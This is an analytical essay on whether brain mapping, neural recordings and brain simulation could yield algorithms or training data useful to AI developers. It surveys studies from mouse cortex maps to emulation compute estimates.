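Byrnes's case for connectomics, published in 2023, rests on a comparison between a brain and a trained neural network. Let θ stand for a network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Training starts from initial values θ₀ and applies a learning algorithm A to a body of experience D:

θ = A(θ₀, D)

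Someone who copied a finished language model would have its parameters and could run it. But they would not have the training program, and many different training programs could have produced similar parameters. Byrnes argues from four premises that a map of the cortex leaves AI developers in much the same position.

Byrnes starts from the view that human intelligence comes mainly from large-scale learning algorithms, and that the cortex runs roughly the same one throughout. On this view, a newborn's cortex would contain little knowledge but a very good method for acquiring it.

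So most of the detail in an adult's cortical wiring comes from experience. A connectome shows which of its thousands of possible partners each neuron connected to, and gives some idea of how strong each connection became. In the notation above, a connectome partly measures θ and provides only indirect evidence about A.

Byrnes also thinks AI developers lack A. In a later forum discussion, he points out that language models are already very good at applying existing knowledge, so a developer would want to learn how an animal works out something new rather than what a particular animal knows.

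The last premise is that another map would add little to what is known about the cortex. Researchers have already published many studies of cortical cell types, layers and recurring circuits, along with atlases showing which genes each type of mouse cell uses. If the cortex repeats one design, a small sample should reveal it, and a map a thousand times larger would mostly contain more examples of that design. Byrnes concludes that further advances in connectomics would help only slightly with understanding the cortical algorithm, but much more with understanding the hypothalamus and brainstem, which Byrnes wants to map for AI safety.

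The premise about what AI developers want is weaker than it appears. AI companies guard their trained parameters closely, because anyone who obtained them could run the model without paying to train it. Trained parameters are worthless only to someone who cannot run them or has no use for what the network learned. Both are true of a mouse connectome, because it lacks the molecular information needed to run the circuit accurately, and a mouse's knowledge of its surroundings has little commercial use. A human brain map detailed enough to run would be valuable, but by then researchers would be close to a full emulation.

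Of the premises, the last depends most on the cortex being uniform. If different areas of cortex use substantially different circuits, a cubic millimetre of visual cortex cannot stand in for the areas involved in planning or language, and each newly mapped region could contain something unfamiliar. The equation also leaves out architecture, meaning the number of layers, what connects to what, and which connections run backwards. Someone could work out most of a language model's architecture from its parameters, and it may be possible to work out most of the brain's architecture from a connectome in the same way.

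### What the mouse cortex map has given AI

The map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex is a good test of Byrnes's argument, because its funder wanted better AI. IARPA, the American intelligence research agency, funded it through MICrONS (Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks), a programme that aimed to reverse-engineer the brain's algorithms and use them in machine learning. In the Allen Institute's *Scientists complete largest wiring diagram and functional map of the brain*, a former IARPA programme manager calls the result the first platform for studying structure and function "at scales necessary to understand intelligence".

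Besides the wiring, the programme measured the cells' shapes and the activity of over 70,000 of the neurons. The researchers put an early version online in 2021 and published their main analyses in *Nature* and a related journal in April 2025. They found that inhibitory neurons, which make other cells less likely to fire, connect selectively to particular types of cell. They also found a general wiring rule that neurons that respond to similar features are more likely to connect, even across layers and between visual areas.

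The wiring rule gave AI developers nothing new to try, because engineers who train artificial recurrent networks, whose units feed back into one another, get the rule without having to build it in. The same researchers trained such networks on a simple classification task, and the networks developed the same pattern by themselves. Cutting connections between similar units harmed performance more than cutting random ones. The discovery is still informative about brains, and it supports the idea that brains and artificial networks arrive at similar solutions.

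No AI company appears to have credited the MICrONS map with an improvement to a widely used system. This is moderate evidence for Byrnes's conclusion, because the data have been public for about five years and the programme paid some capable people to look for algorithms in them. But companies do not have to disclose where their ideas come from, and Schons reports that proofreading is unfinished, so parts of the wiring map remain unreliable. Five years is also a short time, given that thirty passed between Hubel and Wiesel's recordings and a practical convolutional network.

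### Learning and human cortex

Researchers could compare several connectomes instead of relying on the single snapshot in Byrnes's argument. Mapping the same region in animals of different ages, or in trained and untrained animals, might show how learning changes the wiring. Cheap scanning would make this much easier. Nobody would make fifty mouse maps at hundreds of millions of dollars each, but Schons expects each one after the first to cost only tens of millions.

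A series of maps would still reveal much less about learning than watching it happen in one brain. Scanning destroys the brain, so each map has to come from a different animal, and no synapse appears in more than one map. Researchers could measure how the distribution of synapse sizes shifts with age, but many learning rules could produce the same shift. To choose between the rules, they would need to know how individual synapses changed and which signals passed through them during that time.

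Even one map contains some clues about learning. An axon, the fibre that carries a neuron's output, sometimes makes two synapses onto the same branch of another cell. Both have been exposed to nearly the same signals, so they should be about the same size if size depends on those signals. Researchers at the Salk Institute and their colleagues found in 2015 that such pairs in a rat's hippocampus were almost identical in size, while synapses in general varied enormously. This finding rules out theories in which synapse size is mostly random. It does not identify the rule that sets the size, and it came from a volume of tissue far smaller than a cubic millimetre.

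Researchers could learn more from molecular labels, because plasticity depends on particular receptors and enzymes at the synapse. An expansion microscopy map with those proteins stained might show which synapses had recently changed or were ready to change. Expansion microscopy therefore probably has more potential spillover than electron microscopy, though both produce wiring maps. Byrnes would reply that smaller studies can measure the same molecules without a connectome. That is a good reason to think the extra spillover is small, but combining the molecules, the wiring and a record of activity in one piece of tissue would be new.

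Another objection, raised by a critic of emulation research in a forum debate with Byrnes, is that human cortex might offer AI developers new ideas even if mouse cortex does not. The possibility deserves attention because humans can do mathematics and mice cannot. If human cortex differs mainly in size, the lesson is to build larger networks, which AI companies already know to do. If it contains a distinctive local circuit, a cubic millimetre should be enough to show it, and researchers have already mapped a piece of human cortex of about that size. A whole human connectome would add something important mainly if the difference lay in the long-range connections between areas. Nobody can yet rule that out, but judging by the scanning figures, checking would take decades.

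### The claim that a fly's wiring is ten times better than a transformer

Some researchers have put a connectome directly into an AI system instead of looking for principles first. Joshua Vogelstein's group at Johns Hopkins University did this with the connectome of a fruit fly larva. Their paper, *Biological Processing Units* (Yu, Qin et al., 2025), is probably the source of a claim that a fly-derived network is ten times more efficient than a transformer. It reports that the network was "nearly 10x better than any size transformer", but this refers to accuracy on chess puzzles after training on only 10,000 games. The paper contains no measurement of energy use.

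The network has about 3,000 units, one for each neuron, and 65,000 connections. The strength of a connection is the number of synapses the map shows between two neurons, with a plus or minus sign depending on whether the sending cell excites or inhibits. If W is the table of these strengths, x(t) the activity of all the units at step t and e(t) the input, then the network follows the rule:

x(t+1) = f(W x(t) + e(t))

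The function f typically replaces negative values with zero. Training leaves W fixed and adjusts only the layers that feed data into the network and read the answer out.

The fly network scored 98% on pictures of handwritten digits, compared with 97% for a conventional network with the same number of trained parameters and a fixed random middle layer. On small colour photographs, the scores were 58% and 52%. These are modest gains on easy tests, and other results make it doubtful that the fly's visual wiring was responsible. When Yu and colleagues fed the pictures in through one group of sensory neurons at a time, 26 neurons that normally deal with breathing did better than 29 that deal with sight, at least with little training data.

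The group also enlarged the network to up to five times its original size by adding artificial neurons. Their wiring matched the real brain only in broad statistics, such as how densely sensory, internal and output neurons connect to one another. Accuracy on the photographs kept rising as the network grew. In the largest version, the real wiring accounted for only one twenty-fifth of the possible connections, so the improvement came from size and broad statistics, not from more of the fly's actual circuit.

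The chess comparison is less fair to the transformer. The transformers in the benchmark receive the position as a string of characters and have to learn how the pieces move. The fly network takes its input from a separate trained network, which receives the board as a diagram of squares, with links for potential moves and labels for legal moves, captures and defended pieces. This diagram already contains much of what a beginner has to learn, which would explain why the system solved 59% of the puzzles after 10,000 games and only 63% after a million. After 10,000 games, when the tenfold gap is largest, a transformer that started without this information is bound to do poorly.

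Yu and colleagues also report a version that solved almost 92% of the puzzles and beat a transformer with 9 million parameters. That version used a conventional search program to look six moves ahead, which the transformer did not have. Without search, a fly-based system outperformed a transformer when each had about 2 million parameters, but its input again went through an image-processing network designed for the board.

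To find out whether the fly's wiring mattered, the group would have had to replace it with scrambled wiring and train everything else the same way. They report no such test for chess. *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, a 2026 paper on the fly visual system, makes a stricter comparison, testing the real connectome against a random network with the same number of connections and against a rewired one in which each neuron also keeps its original number of inputs and outputs.

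Other researchers are doing similar work. *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system* (2026) also uses randomised versions of the fly's wiring alongside the real wiring. In *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks* (2026), the network takes only its pattern of connections from the map of the adult fly's brain, and training sets the strength of each connection. One of the network's two tasks is adding numbers.

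Even if a network with a fly's wiring clearly outperformed one with scrambled wiring, that would not be enough reason for an AI developer to use it. A fly's brain has to fit in a tiny head, which favors short connections. Software has no such limit, so a less restricted design might perform even better.

The results from the fly larva therefore give little reason to expect large gains from copying a connectome, but they show that researchers will try it as soon as a map is available. Vogelstein and some co-authors work at the company Pomegranate Intelligence, and their paper ends with a proposal to repeat the work with larger brains and eventually the human connectome. If they or others find a real advantage in a mouse map, the method will already exist, and Byrnes's argument will need revising.

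## Neural recording

A connectome shows the connections in a circuit but not the signals that passed through them, which recording captures. If researchers also track what the animal saw and did, they get matched inputs and outputs, such as a picture and the neural responses to it. Machine learning depends on data of this kind, so recording may offer a more direct route to AI than scanning does.

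Recordings also show how much a neuron's behaviour varies. A cell in mouse visual cortex often responds differently to the same picture at different times, partly because the mouse is sometimes running or more alert. A map of dead tissue shows little of this variation. Theorists can use recordings made over several days to infer learning rules.

### Coverage, speed and resolution

Calcium imaging records the most individual neurons. *OmniMouse* (Willeke, Turishcheva et al., 2026) combined 323 sessions from 73 mice into a dataset of more than 2.3 million neurons in visual cortex, or about 7,000 per session, with 6 to 14 readings a second. Brain tissue scatters light, so experiments like these mostly reach the upper half of the cortex. The fluorescent indicator also fades more slowly than a neuron fires, so a faster microscope alone would not separate the spikes.

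Electrodes pick up the voltage of each spike directly. *Time-Evolving Dynamical System for Learning Latent Representations of Mouse Visual Neural Activity* (2024) analyses simultaneous recordings from six visual areas of the mouse brain, made with Neuropixels, thin silicon probes that carry hundreds of electrical contacts. It uses 10-millisecond time steps, roughly ten times finer than calcium imaging allows. But it covers only about 300 neurons in each mouse, even though the researchers chose the five mice with the most usable cells.

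Ultrasound reaches deep into the brain, but it detects the extra blood that flows to active neurons rather than their spikes, with a delay of about a second. Each point in the image is about a tenth of a millimetre across, enough to contain about 120 neurons in mouse cortex. The company Merge is working on better ultrasound methods, and one participant in a 2026 forum discussion thinks they could eventually resolve single neurons throughout the brain, though none can yet.

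| Method | Coverage in a mouse | Readings per second |
|---|---|---|
| Calcium imaging, typical session | About 7,000 neurons | 6 to 14 |
| Calcium imaging, largest | About a million neurons | About 2 |
| Electrode probes | Hundreds to a few thousand neurons | Fast enough to time each spike |
| Ultrasound | Most of the brain, in groups of about 120 neurons | A few at most |

Researchers can rarely open a healthy person's skull, so most human data come from coarser methods. Functional MRI measures changes in blood oxygen, and each point in its images usually contains at least 100,000 neurons. EEG (electrodes on the scalp) and MEG (magnetic sensors around the head) are fast but blur together the activity of large areas of the brain.

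Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the field's capacity to acquire data has grown about fivefold per decade since the 1980s. If the number of neurons in the largest recordings grew at that rate, it would take about 26 years to get from one million to all 70 million neurons in a mouse brain.

### Brain imitation learning

The best-known argument that recordings could speed up AI comes from the writer Gwern Branwen, who credits the idea to a pseudonymous online commentator. In *WBE and DRL* (2018), Branwen argues that a developer could train an ordinary neural network and use recordings from many brains to guide it. Branwen objects that people usually consider only two ways to build an artificial brain, which are learning everything from scratch or scanning one brain and copying all of it.

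Branwen describes one way to train a neural network on brain recordings. Researchers show a set of images to many people and record each person's brain activity. They train a network to match the first person's activity, adjust its starting parameters slightly, and repeat the process with the next person. After enough people, the starting parameters should reflect only what the brains have in common. The researchers then train the network on some other task and check whether it learns faster or generalises better than a standard one. In another version, they penalise a network for treating two images as alike when the brain responds to them differently.

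Branwen later called this "brain imitation learning" and compared it to the way language models acquire general abilities from huge amounts of text before anyone trains them for a particular use. Branwen points out that emulation researchers will spend decades collecting data before they can copy a whole brain, and that someone is bound to use the data in the meantime. On this view, AI trained on brain data would arrive years or decades before the first emulation.

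A network that imitates brain activity can have any architecture, so the proposal avoids the common objection that the brain's architecture evolved to suit biological neurons and may not suit artificial ones. But the proposal works only if there is enough data, the data contain something useful that developers can't get more cheaply from text, images or video, and a training method can extract it. Branwen was cautious about the second condition in 2018, conceding that the early results were not necessarily the best on any task and suspecting that a simpler approach with far more ordinary data would usually work.

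### How the recordings compare with a language model's training text

Willeke and colleagues report a dataset of more than 150 billion "neural tokens", each a single reading from one neuron. Meta trained Llama 3, a language model it released in 2024, on about 15 trillion text tokens, each a word or part of a word. By token count, the neural dataset is about 1% of the size of Llama 3's training text, even though it is one of the largest single-neuron datasets in the world.

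The count flatters the recordings, because the 7,000 or so neurons in a session are all responding to the same scene. Hours are another way to compare the two:

150 billion readings / (7,000 neurons × 10 readings per second) ≈ 2.1 million seconds, or about 600 hours

Someone reading 250 words a minute would need around 85,000 years, or 750 million hours, to read Llama 3's training text, assuming about three-quarters of a word per token. That is more than a million times as long as the mice spent in the experiments. Comparing hours understates how much data the recordings contain, since thousands of neurons reveal more about a scene than one would, so the real gap is probably between a hundredfold and a millionfold.

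The gap in the raw number of readings could close quickly. A microscope that recorded a million neurons twice a second would produce 7.2 billion readings an hour and pass 15 trillion in about 2,100 hours. A large recording programme such as Astera's could plausibly fund that. But most of the new readings would come from recording more neurons while animals watched the same films, and it is unclear how much those readings would add.

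Willeke and colleagues tested whether more data improves models that predict mouse brain activity. They scored each model by the correlation between predicted and actual activity, where 1 would be perfect. Training a model with 5 million parameters on 323 sessions instead of 8 raised its score from 0.27 to 0.35 when it could use both the video and the activity of some neighbouring neurons, but only from 0.25 to 0.28 without the video. Even with all the data, models with more than 80 million parameters did hardly any better than smaller ones, whereas the largest language models have many billions. Willeke and colleagues conclude that data are the bottleneck. They also suggest that larger and richer datasets might unlock abilities that appear suddenly, as some did in language models, but their results don't show this yet.

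Recordings of people add many more hours of data. According to *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (2026), a single large model of human brain activity requires tens of thousands of hours of data from many kinds of device. The paper also warns that treating brain data as a general resource for training AI will probably increase the incentive to collect it outside hospitals and research. This could plausibly lead to much larger datasets, but consumer devices would mostly collect the coarsest kind of data.

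### A model of mouse visual cortex

The most impressive recent use of recordings is a model of the mouse visual system, described in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (Wang, Fahey et al., *Nature*, 2025). The researchers recorded about 135,000 neurons in 14 mice watching videos, and trained the main part of their network, the core, on more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight of the mice.

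The network has four parts. The first works out what the scene looked like from the position of the mouse's eye. The second takes in running speed and pupil size, which indicate how alert the mouse is. The third, the core, combines these with the video, and the fourth turns the core's output into a prediction for each neuron.

To test whether the core had learned something general, the researchers froze it and fitted the other three parts to new mice. With the frozen core, the model needed less than 30 minutes of recording from a new mouse to score above 0.65, on a scale that adjusts for noise in the neurons. A model trained from scratch needed more than an hour. The network also predicted responses to artificial patterns such as moving stripes and flashing dots, though it had trained only on natural videos. With 16 minutes of a new mouse's responses to video, it predicted responses to the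 stripes as well as a model trained from scratch did with over an hour.

This is good evidence for the part of Branwen's argument about shared structure. Mouse brains share enough structure for a network to learn it from several mice and apply it to another. But the model outputs the activity of mouse neurons, which no AI company needs, and Wang and colleagues did not test whether the core would help a network recognise objects or steer a robot.

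The model may also process what it is shown differently from the mouse. *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?* (2026) applies standard neuroscience techniques to the inside of the network and finds that it predicts neurons reasonably well but, because of this difference, is only a "partial digital twin". The difference would not matter for AI if the network's own way of processing turned out to be useful. But it is a warning for brain imitation learning, because a network can match a circuit's output without learning whatever makes the circuit good at its job.

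### Training image classifiers on mouse and monkey recordings

Other researchers have used brain data directly in training ordinary AI systems, mostly hoping to make image classifiers more robust. Classifiers often fail when a picture contains random noise that a person would barely notice, or when someone makes almost invisible changes to the pixels to cause a wrong answer, which is called an adversarial attack.

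Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019), in *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, tried to reduce these failures with recordings from mice. IARPA, which paid for the mouse cortex map, also supported this work. The team showed each mouse 5,100 greyscale pictures while recording around 8,000 neurons. For every picture i, they treated the neurons' responses as a long list of numbers, subtracted the average response and scaled the result to a standard length, giving a vector eᵢ. The similarity of two pictures, as far as the mouse's neurons were concerned, was then

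Sᵢⱼ = eᵢ · eⱼ

which is close to 1 if the pictures produce nearly the same pattern of activity. They trained a standard classifier to minimise

L = L_task + α L_similarity

The first term penalises wrong answers, and the second, weighted by α, penalises differences between the network's internal similarities and the mouse's.

At the highest level of random noise, the mouse-trained classifier got about 50% of pictures right, compared with about 20% for the same network without the mouse data. It lost a little accuracy on clean pictures. The raw recordings were too noisy to produce the benefit, so the researchers trained a separate network to predict each neuron's response and used its predictions instead. A model like Wang and colleagues' could therefore help AI after all, by providing cleaner training data than the recordings it was built from.

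The results on adversarial attacks were much weaker. The table gives the smallest pixel change that fooled each network on a typical picture, as a fraction of the full range of brightness. A larger number means a more robust network.

| What the network trained with | Smallest change that fooled it |
|---|---|
| Pictures and labels only | 0.0025 |
| Similarities from another image network | 0.0028 |
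| Scrambled mouse similarities | 0.0030 |
| Mouse similarities | 0.0034 |
| Adversarial training | 0.029 |

More than half the improvement also appeared with scrambled data, so that part didn't depend on what the mouse's neurons represented. Adversarial training, in which developers generate attacks and train the network to resist them, did more than eight times as well as the mouse data. Li and colleagues point out that adversarial training takes a lot of computation and protects mainly against the kind of attack used in training, while the mouse data gave some protection against several kinds. A developer who wanted a robust classifier would still have chosen adversarial training.

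In experiments with monkeys, too, scrambled recordings have improved accuracy about as much as real ones. Federer and colleagues (2019), in *Improved object recognition using neural networks*, used recordings from 392 neurons in the visual cortex of three anaesthetised monkeys to guide an object classifier. *Improving the Accuracy and Robustness of CNNs* (2022) tries a similar approach with about 100 neurons per monkey. It finds that the accuracy gains from real and scrambled recordings are within 0.4 percentage points of each other, and reports that this agrees with Federer and colleagues' results. The real recordings did make the network more resistant to adversarial attack. *Towards robust vision by multi-task learning on monkey visual cortex* (2021) also reports a gain in robustness after training one network to both classify pictures and predict the activity of monkey neurons.

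Together, these studies make it likely that recordings carry some real information about robustness. It is more doubtful that the gains in ordinary accuracy come from information in the recordings, because almost any extra constraint, including scrambled recordings, can stop a small network from memorising its training data.

Engineers can make networks robust without brain data, and the resulting networks need not be more like brains. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) finds that nine adversarially trained networks are no closer to recordings from monkey visual cortex than ordinary networks are. A study of 118 vision models by Hoak and colleagues, described in *Gaslight, Gatekeep, V1-V3* (2026), found that models more closely aligned with humans do tend to be more robust, but that the relationship depends on how researchers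 measure alignment.

### Whether the gains survive against strong baselines

The newer experiments start from models already trained on large amounts of ordinary data, which makes them a harder and more relevant test. *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models* (2025) further trains Wav2Vec2.0, a speech model from 2020, to predict brain activity. The tuned model did at least as well as the original on every speech task in the study, and it improved with more brain data.

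The most informative comparison was with a copy of the speech model tuned using a language model instead of brain scans. With enough data, the brain-tuned version matched it. That result is striking scientifically but less so for AI development, because language model output costs almost nothing and brain scans are expensive.

*The One Where They Brain-Tune for Social Cognition* (2025) tunes a model on brain scans of six people watching the television series *Friends*. The model became better at detecting sarcasm, including in clips from other programmes. The researchers compared it with a model tuned on the same episodes without the brain data, so the episodes alone do not explain the improvement. But the model got no better at recognising sentiment and emotion in a different set of videos, and got worse on some measures, so the benefit of the brain data appears to be narrow.

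The largest of the newer studies, *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf, 2026), compared more than 600 vision models with eight sets of brain recordings from monkeys and people. Models trained on more pictures predicted brain activity better, but the gains eventually levelled off. The researchers also trained a small transformer further on recordings. This moderately improved its predictions of brain activity with all but the noisiest dataset, and the improvement carried over to other datasets and grew with more recordings.

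The levelling-off is some of the best evidence that recordings contain information that pictures and labels lack. But information that helps a network predict neural activity may not help it recognise objects. Brains have to keep a body alive on very little energy, and some of their neurons' responses to a picture may have more to do with that than with identifying what the picture shows.

Gokce and colleagues also found that a brain-inspired network, CORnet-S, predicted brain activity unusually well after very little training, but that transformers could overtake it after training on enough images. Similarly, brain data generally helps most when a network is small or has little training data, and the leading AI companies have neither problem.

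Developers may also be able to get the same information by asking people questions, which costs far less than recording their neurons. *Gaslight, Gatekeep, V1-V3* cites a 2023 study by Muttenthaler and colleagues, who aligned networks with people's judgments of which images looked similar. This made the networks better at predicting brain activity and preserved their performance on other tasks. People's answers also contain only information that people can act on, which is probably closer to what a developer wants.

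A company deciding whether to buy brain data would need to know how many ordinary training examples one recording could replace. Lewis (2026), in *How Much is Brain Data Worth for Machine Learning?*, derives this exchange rate for a simple mathematical model. The rate depends on how closely the brain activity relates to the task, how noisy the recordings and labels are, and how much brain data the developer already has. If one recorded response were worth ten labelled pictures but cost a hundred times as much as a label, it would be a poor purchase. Lewis describes the improvements in earlier experiments as modest and says it is still unclear when to expect them.

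None of these experiments found that recordings improve a leading AI model by more than a cheaper method would. Most used small networks, so a benefit at larger scale is still possible, but the trend with scale is discouraging. Brain imitation learning already has a training method, at least for small gains, and the amount of data could grow quickly. It is doubtful, though, whether the recordings contain much that is both useful and unavailable elsewhere. A clear gain over a strong pretrained model would be good reason to revise that view, provided the experiment used scrambled recordings as a control and compared the result with spending the same budget on labels or human judgments.

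### Models that imitate a person for a minute

In a 2026 forum discussion of a more ambitious use of human recordings, one user expected the first partial brain emulations to come from training large networks on brain data. Each emulation would be a snapshot of a person, able to behave as that person would for a limited time. A 30-second snapshot could answer a simple question. Thousands of snapshots might together do work that no single one could finish, by passing smaller questions to one another.

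The supposed advantage of a snapshot over other AI is that Alice could trust it. If it really judged things as she does, she could let it check the work of other AIs. A critic of emulation research replied that 30 seconds is too short to tell good work from bad, so the system would either let through serious mistakes or reject nearly everything. The critic and a supporter also guessed how long a snapshot would have to last before a large group of them could save the world from dangerous AI within five years. The critic, who acknowledged guessing, was sceptical of 30 minutes, found ten hours more plausible and thought a month would probably be enough. The supporter put the chance of success above 20% for snapshots that lasted six months.

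The critic also argued that a one-minute person would be about as useful as a modern language model, because both can apply what they already know but neither can spend a week learning a subject and forming new concepts. Byrnes likewise calls language models a kind of low-fidelity emulation of what people already know. Language models acquired this ability without any neural recording, by training on existing text, which is a direct record of human behaviour.

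If that is right, the short imitations would add little to what AI can do, and the long ones would require data on how the brain changes as a person works, which these recordings mostly lack. Working on a problem for ten hours changes a person through plasticity that unfolds over minutes and hours. A network that had only learned to predict the next few seconds of brain activity would not have been trained to reproduce those changes correctly, and would drift away from the person it was imitating.

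The critic still thought that short imitations could be dangerous, because an AI company could train one further until it was more capable and less human. A company would do that only if the imitation were a better starting point than its own latest model. That would have been much easier to achieve in 2018, when Branwen first wrote about the idea, because AI models were much weaker then.

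## Neuron models and simulation engineering

Recordings show what neurons did during an experiment. To predict what they would do next, researchers need equations that describe a neuron, software that solves those equations for millions or billions of cells, and computers that can run the software. People often call all of this simulation, but the parts could affect AI in different ways. The equations might help AI developers design a better artificial neuron. The software and specialised chips would help them only if AI involved much the same computing problems as simulating a brain.

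### Equations for one neuron

The leaky integrate-and-fire model is one of the simplest models of a spiking neuron. It describes the voltage u across the cell's outer membrane:

τ du/dt = −(u − u_rest) + R I(t)

Here I(t) is the current arriving from other neurons, R is the membrane's electrical resistance and u_rest is the resting voltage. The first term on the right is the leak, which pulls the voltage u back toward rest at a rate set by τ. When u reaches a threshold, the neuron spikes and the voltage returns to u_rest.

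Suppose the resting voltage is −70 millivolts, the threshold is −55 and τ is 20 milliseconds. A steady input worth 10 millivolts (R × I) raises the voltage to −60, where it stays, so the neuron never fires. With an input worth 20 millivolts, the voltage crosses the threshold after about 28 milliseconds, and the neuron fires about 36 times a second. A unit in most AI networks adds up its inputs, applies a fixed function and passes on a number, with no voltage that builds up over time.

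Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that this model needs 4 to 40 arithmetic operations per millisecond of simulated time. It is popular for large simulations because it needs so little computation, but it leaves out features such as rapid bursts of spikes. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, published in 1952, was derived from experiments on the giant nerve fibre of a squid. It calculates separate flows of sodium and potassium through channels that open and close with the voltage. It reproduces the shape of real spikes, but needs from a few hundred to well over a thousand operations per millisecond.

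In their basic form, both models treat the neuron as a single point. A multi-compartment model divides its branches into segments, each with its own voltage, and lets current flow between neighbours. For segment k, with C its capacity to store charge:

C dV_k/dt = −I_ion,k + I_syn,k + Σ_j g_kj (V_j − V_k)

The first two terms are the currents through the segment's ion channels and synapses. The last term adds up the currents from each neighbouring segment j, which depend on the difference in voltage and on how easily current flows between the two segments (g_kj). A synapse's position therefore matters. Two signals that arrive together on one branch can set off a local spike there, while the same signals on separate branches may have little effect. Zanichelli and colleagues report that two to five compartments may often be enough, though a highly detailed model could need hundreds.

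All these equations describe forward dynamics, and much of the science behind them is decades old. In *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, djbinder says this part of emulation is probably tractable. The main open questions are how much detail is necessary and what parameter values to use for each kind of cell.

Modellers used to adjust those values by hand until the simulated spikes looked right. Some now use simulators that calculate how to change each value to reduce the error, a method adapted from how AI developers train networks. Someone could also use such a simulator to train a network of realistic neurons on a practical task, which seems a more plausible route to better AI than the equations alone.

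### The computing needed for a human brain

The computing an emulation would need depends on how detailed it must be, which nobody knows. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 estimates for a human brain ran from 10^15 to 10^30 arithmetic operations a second (FLOP/s). Djbinder works through a case near the lower end of that range, using Zanichelli and colleagues' figures for neurons with five Hodgkin-Huxley compartments. The simulated synapses weaken or strengthen briefly with repeated use, but the simulation leaves out learning. It advances in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, or 10,000 steps for each second of brain time.

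Neurons: 8.6 × 10^10 neurons × 3.45 × 10^6 FLOP/s each ≈ 3.0 × 10^17 FLOP/s

Synapses: 1.7 × 10^14 synapses × 8.0 × 10^4 FLOP/s each ≈ 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s

The total is about 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s, and synapses account for 98% of it. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can do 67 trillion operations a second (67 TFLOP/s) on its general-purpose circuits, so simulating the brain in real time would take about 209,000 H100s.

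Moving the data is a bigger problem than doing the arithmetic. Each synapse needs about 16 bytes of memory, and a simulation that updates every synapse at every step has to read all of that memory 10,000 times a second. That comes to 27 billion gigabytes a second, or the full memory bandwidth of 9 million H100s. Djbinder thinks a real system could reuse enough data to need only 400,000 to a million chips.

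Most updates to synapses at every time step are unnecessary, because a typical cortical neuron fires only one to five times a second and no spikes reach its synapses in between. In event-driven simulation, the computer updates a synapse only when a spike arrives, calculating in one go how its state has changed since the last one. This takes about 100 operations per spike. Updating the synapse at every step takes 8 operations per step, or 80,000 a second. At one spike a second, the event-driven method does about 800 times less arithmetic for synapses.

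The table gives the number of H100s needed for each resource, using djbinder's figures and an average of one spike per neuron per second.

| Resource | Every synapse updated at every step | Synapses updated only when a spike arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 209,000 | About 5,000 |
| Memory to hold the synapses | 34,000 | 34,000 |
| Memory bandwidth | 9 million | 12,000 to 36,000 |

The middle row does not change, because the computer has to store a synapse whether or not it is active. Djbinder's conclusion that storage becomes the limit and bandwidth no longer matters may not hold. Spikes arrive at scattered places in memory, and djbinder expects chips reading data this way to reach only 10% to 30% of their normal bandwidth, which gives the range in the last row. If neurons fired three times a second, djbinder's more conservative average, the simulation would need 36,000 to 109,000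 chips to supply enough bandwidth, and bandwidth would become the limit again. In either case, memory limits the simulation more than arithmetic does.

Allowing for long-term learning roughly doubles the storage, while storing numbers less precisely and deleting the weakest synapses reduces it. After these changes, Djbinder's central estimate is that the emulation would need 20,000 H100s, costing about $40,000 an hour. The same chips could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model, so an AI company that only wanted useful work would have no reason to choose the emulation.

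### The largest simulations so far

By 2012, researchers had simulated more neurons than the human brain contains. That year, according to The Scientist's *Building a Silicon Brain*, the computer scientist Dharmendra Modha simulated more than 500 billion neurons on 1.5 million processors. The simulation ran 1,500 times slower than a brain, and Modha estimated that running it in real time would take 12 gigawatts of power. Since then, simulations have improved mostly in speed and detail.

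GeekWire (2025) reports that a simulation of a whole mouse cortex, with hundreds of compartments per neuron, took the Fugaku supercomputer at most 32 seconds for each second of brain time. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute, who helped lead the project, said it is not uncommon for even much smaller simulations at this level of detail to run thousands of times slower than real time. He thinks Fugaku could hold a whole monkey brain of 6 billion neurons.

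*CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest recent simulation, which ran 86 billion integrate-and-fire neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 nodes of the Chinese supercomputer LineShine. The paper does not report how fast the simulation runs compared with a living brain.

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Hardware | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modha, 2012 | More than 500 billion | Not given | 1.5 million processors | 1,500 times slower than real time |
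| Human brain, 2024 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 GPUs | About 120 times slower |
| Mouse cortex, 2025 | 9 million | 26 billion | 145,728 Fugaku nodes | 32 times slower |
| Human brain, 2026 | 86 billion | 100 trillion | 18,432 LineShine nodes | Not reported |

None of the recent simulations is close to an emulation. The LineShine model uses brain scans to set roughly how many neurons each small region has and how strongly regions connect, but it places individual synapses at random. The synapses never change, because Feng and colleagues consider the evidence too weak to set learning rules for a whole brain. They compared the model's firing patterns in a healthy state and in epilepsy, but did not test it on a task.

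The mouse model also lacks learning, detailed sensory input, and the effects of neuromodulators, chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons behave. Arkhipov told GeekWire that running such a model doesn't guarantee that it is accurate or complete. These projects show that computers can handle the number of parts in a brain model, but they give AI developers no new information about what a brain does with those parts.

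### Why the software transfers poorly

Mainstream AI spends most of its computing time multiplying large tables of numbers. Nvidia's AI chips have special circuits for this, called tensor cores, which reach about 1,000 TFLOP/s at reduced precision on an H100. The chip's general-purpose circuits reach about 130 at the same precision. Djbinder argues that brain simulation has to use the slower circuits because a table of the brain's connections would be almost all zeros. Each human neuron connects to about 2,000 others out of 86 billion, so only about one in 43 million possible connections exists, and multiplying the whole table would spend nearly all the computing time on zeros.

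This also explains why some estimates make brain simulation look easier than it is. Zanichelli and colleagues compare their figures with the peak speed of large AI clusters, which assumes that the tensor cores are busy. By that measure, 14,000 H100s would provide enough arithmetic to simulate a human brain without event-driven updates, but the real figure is 209,000.

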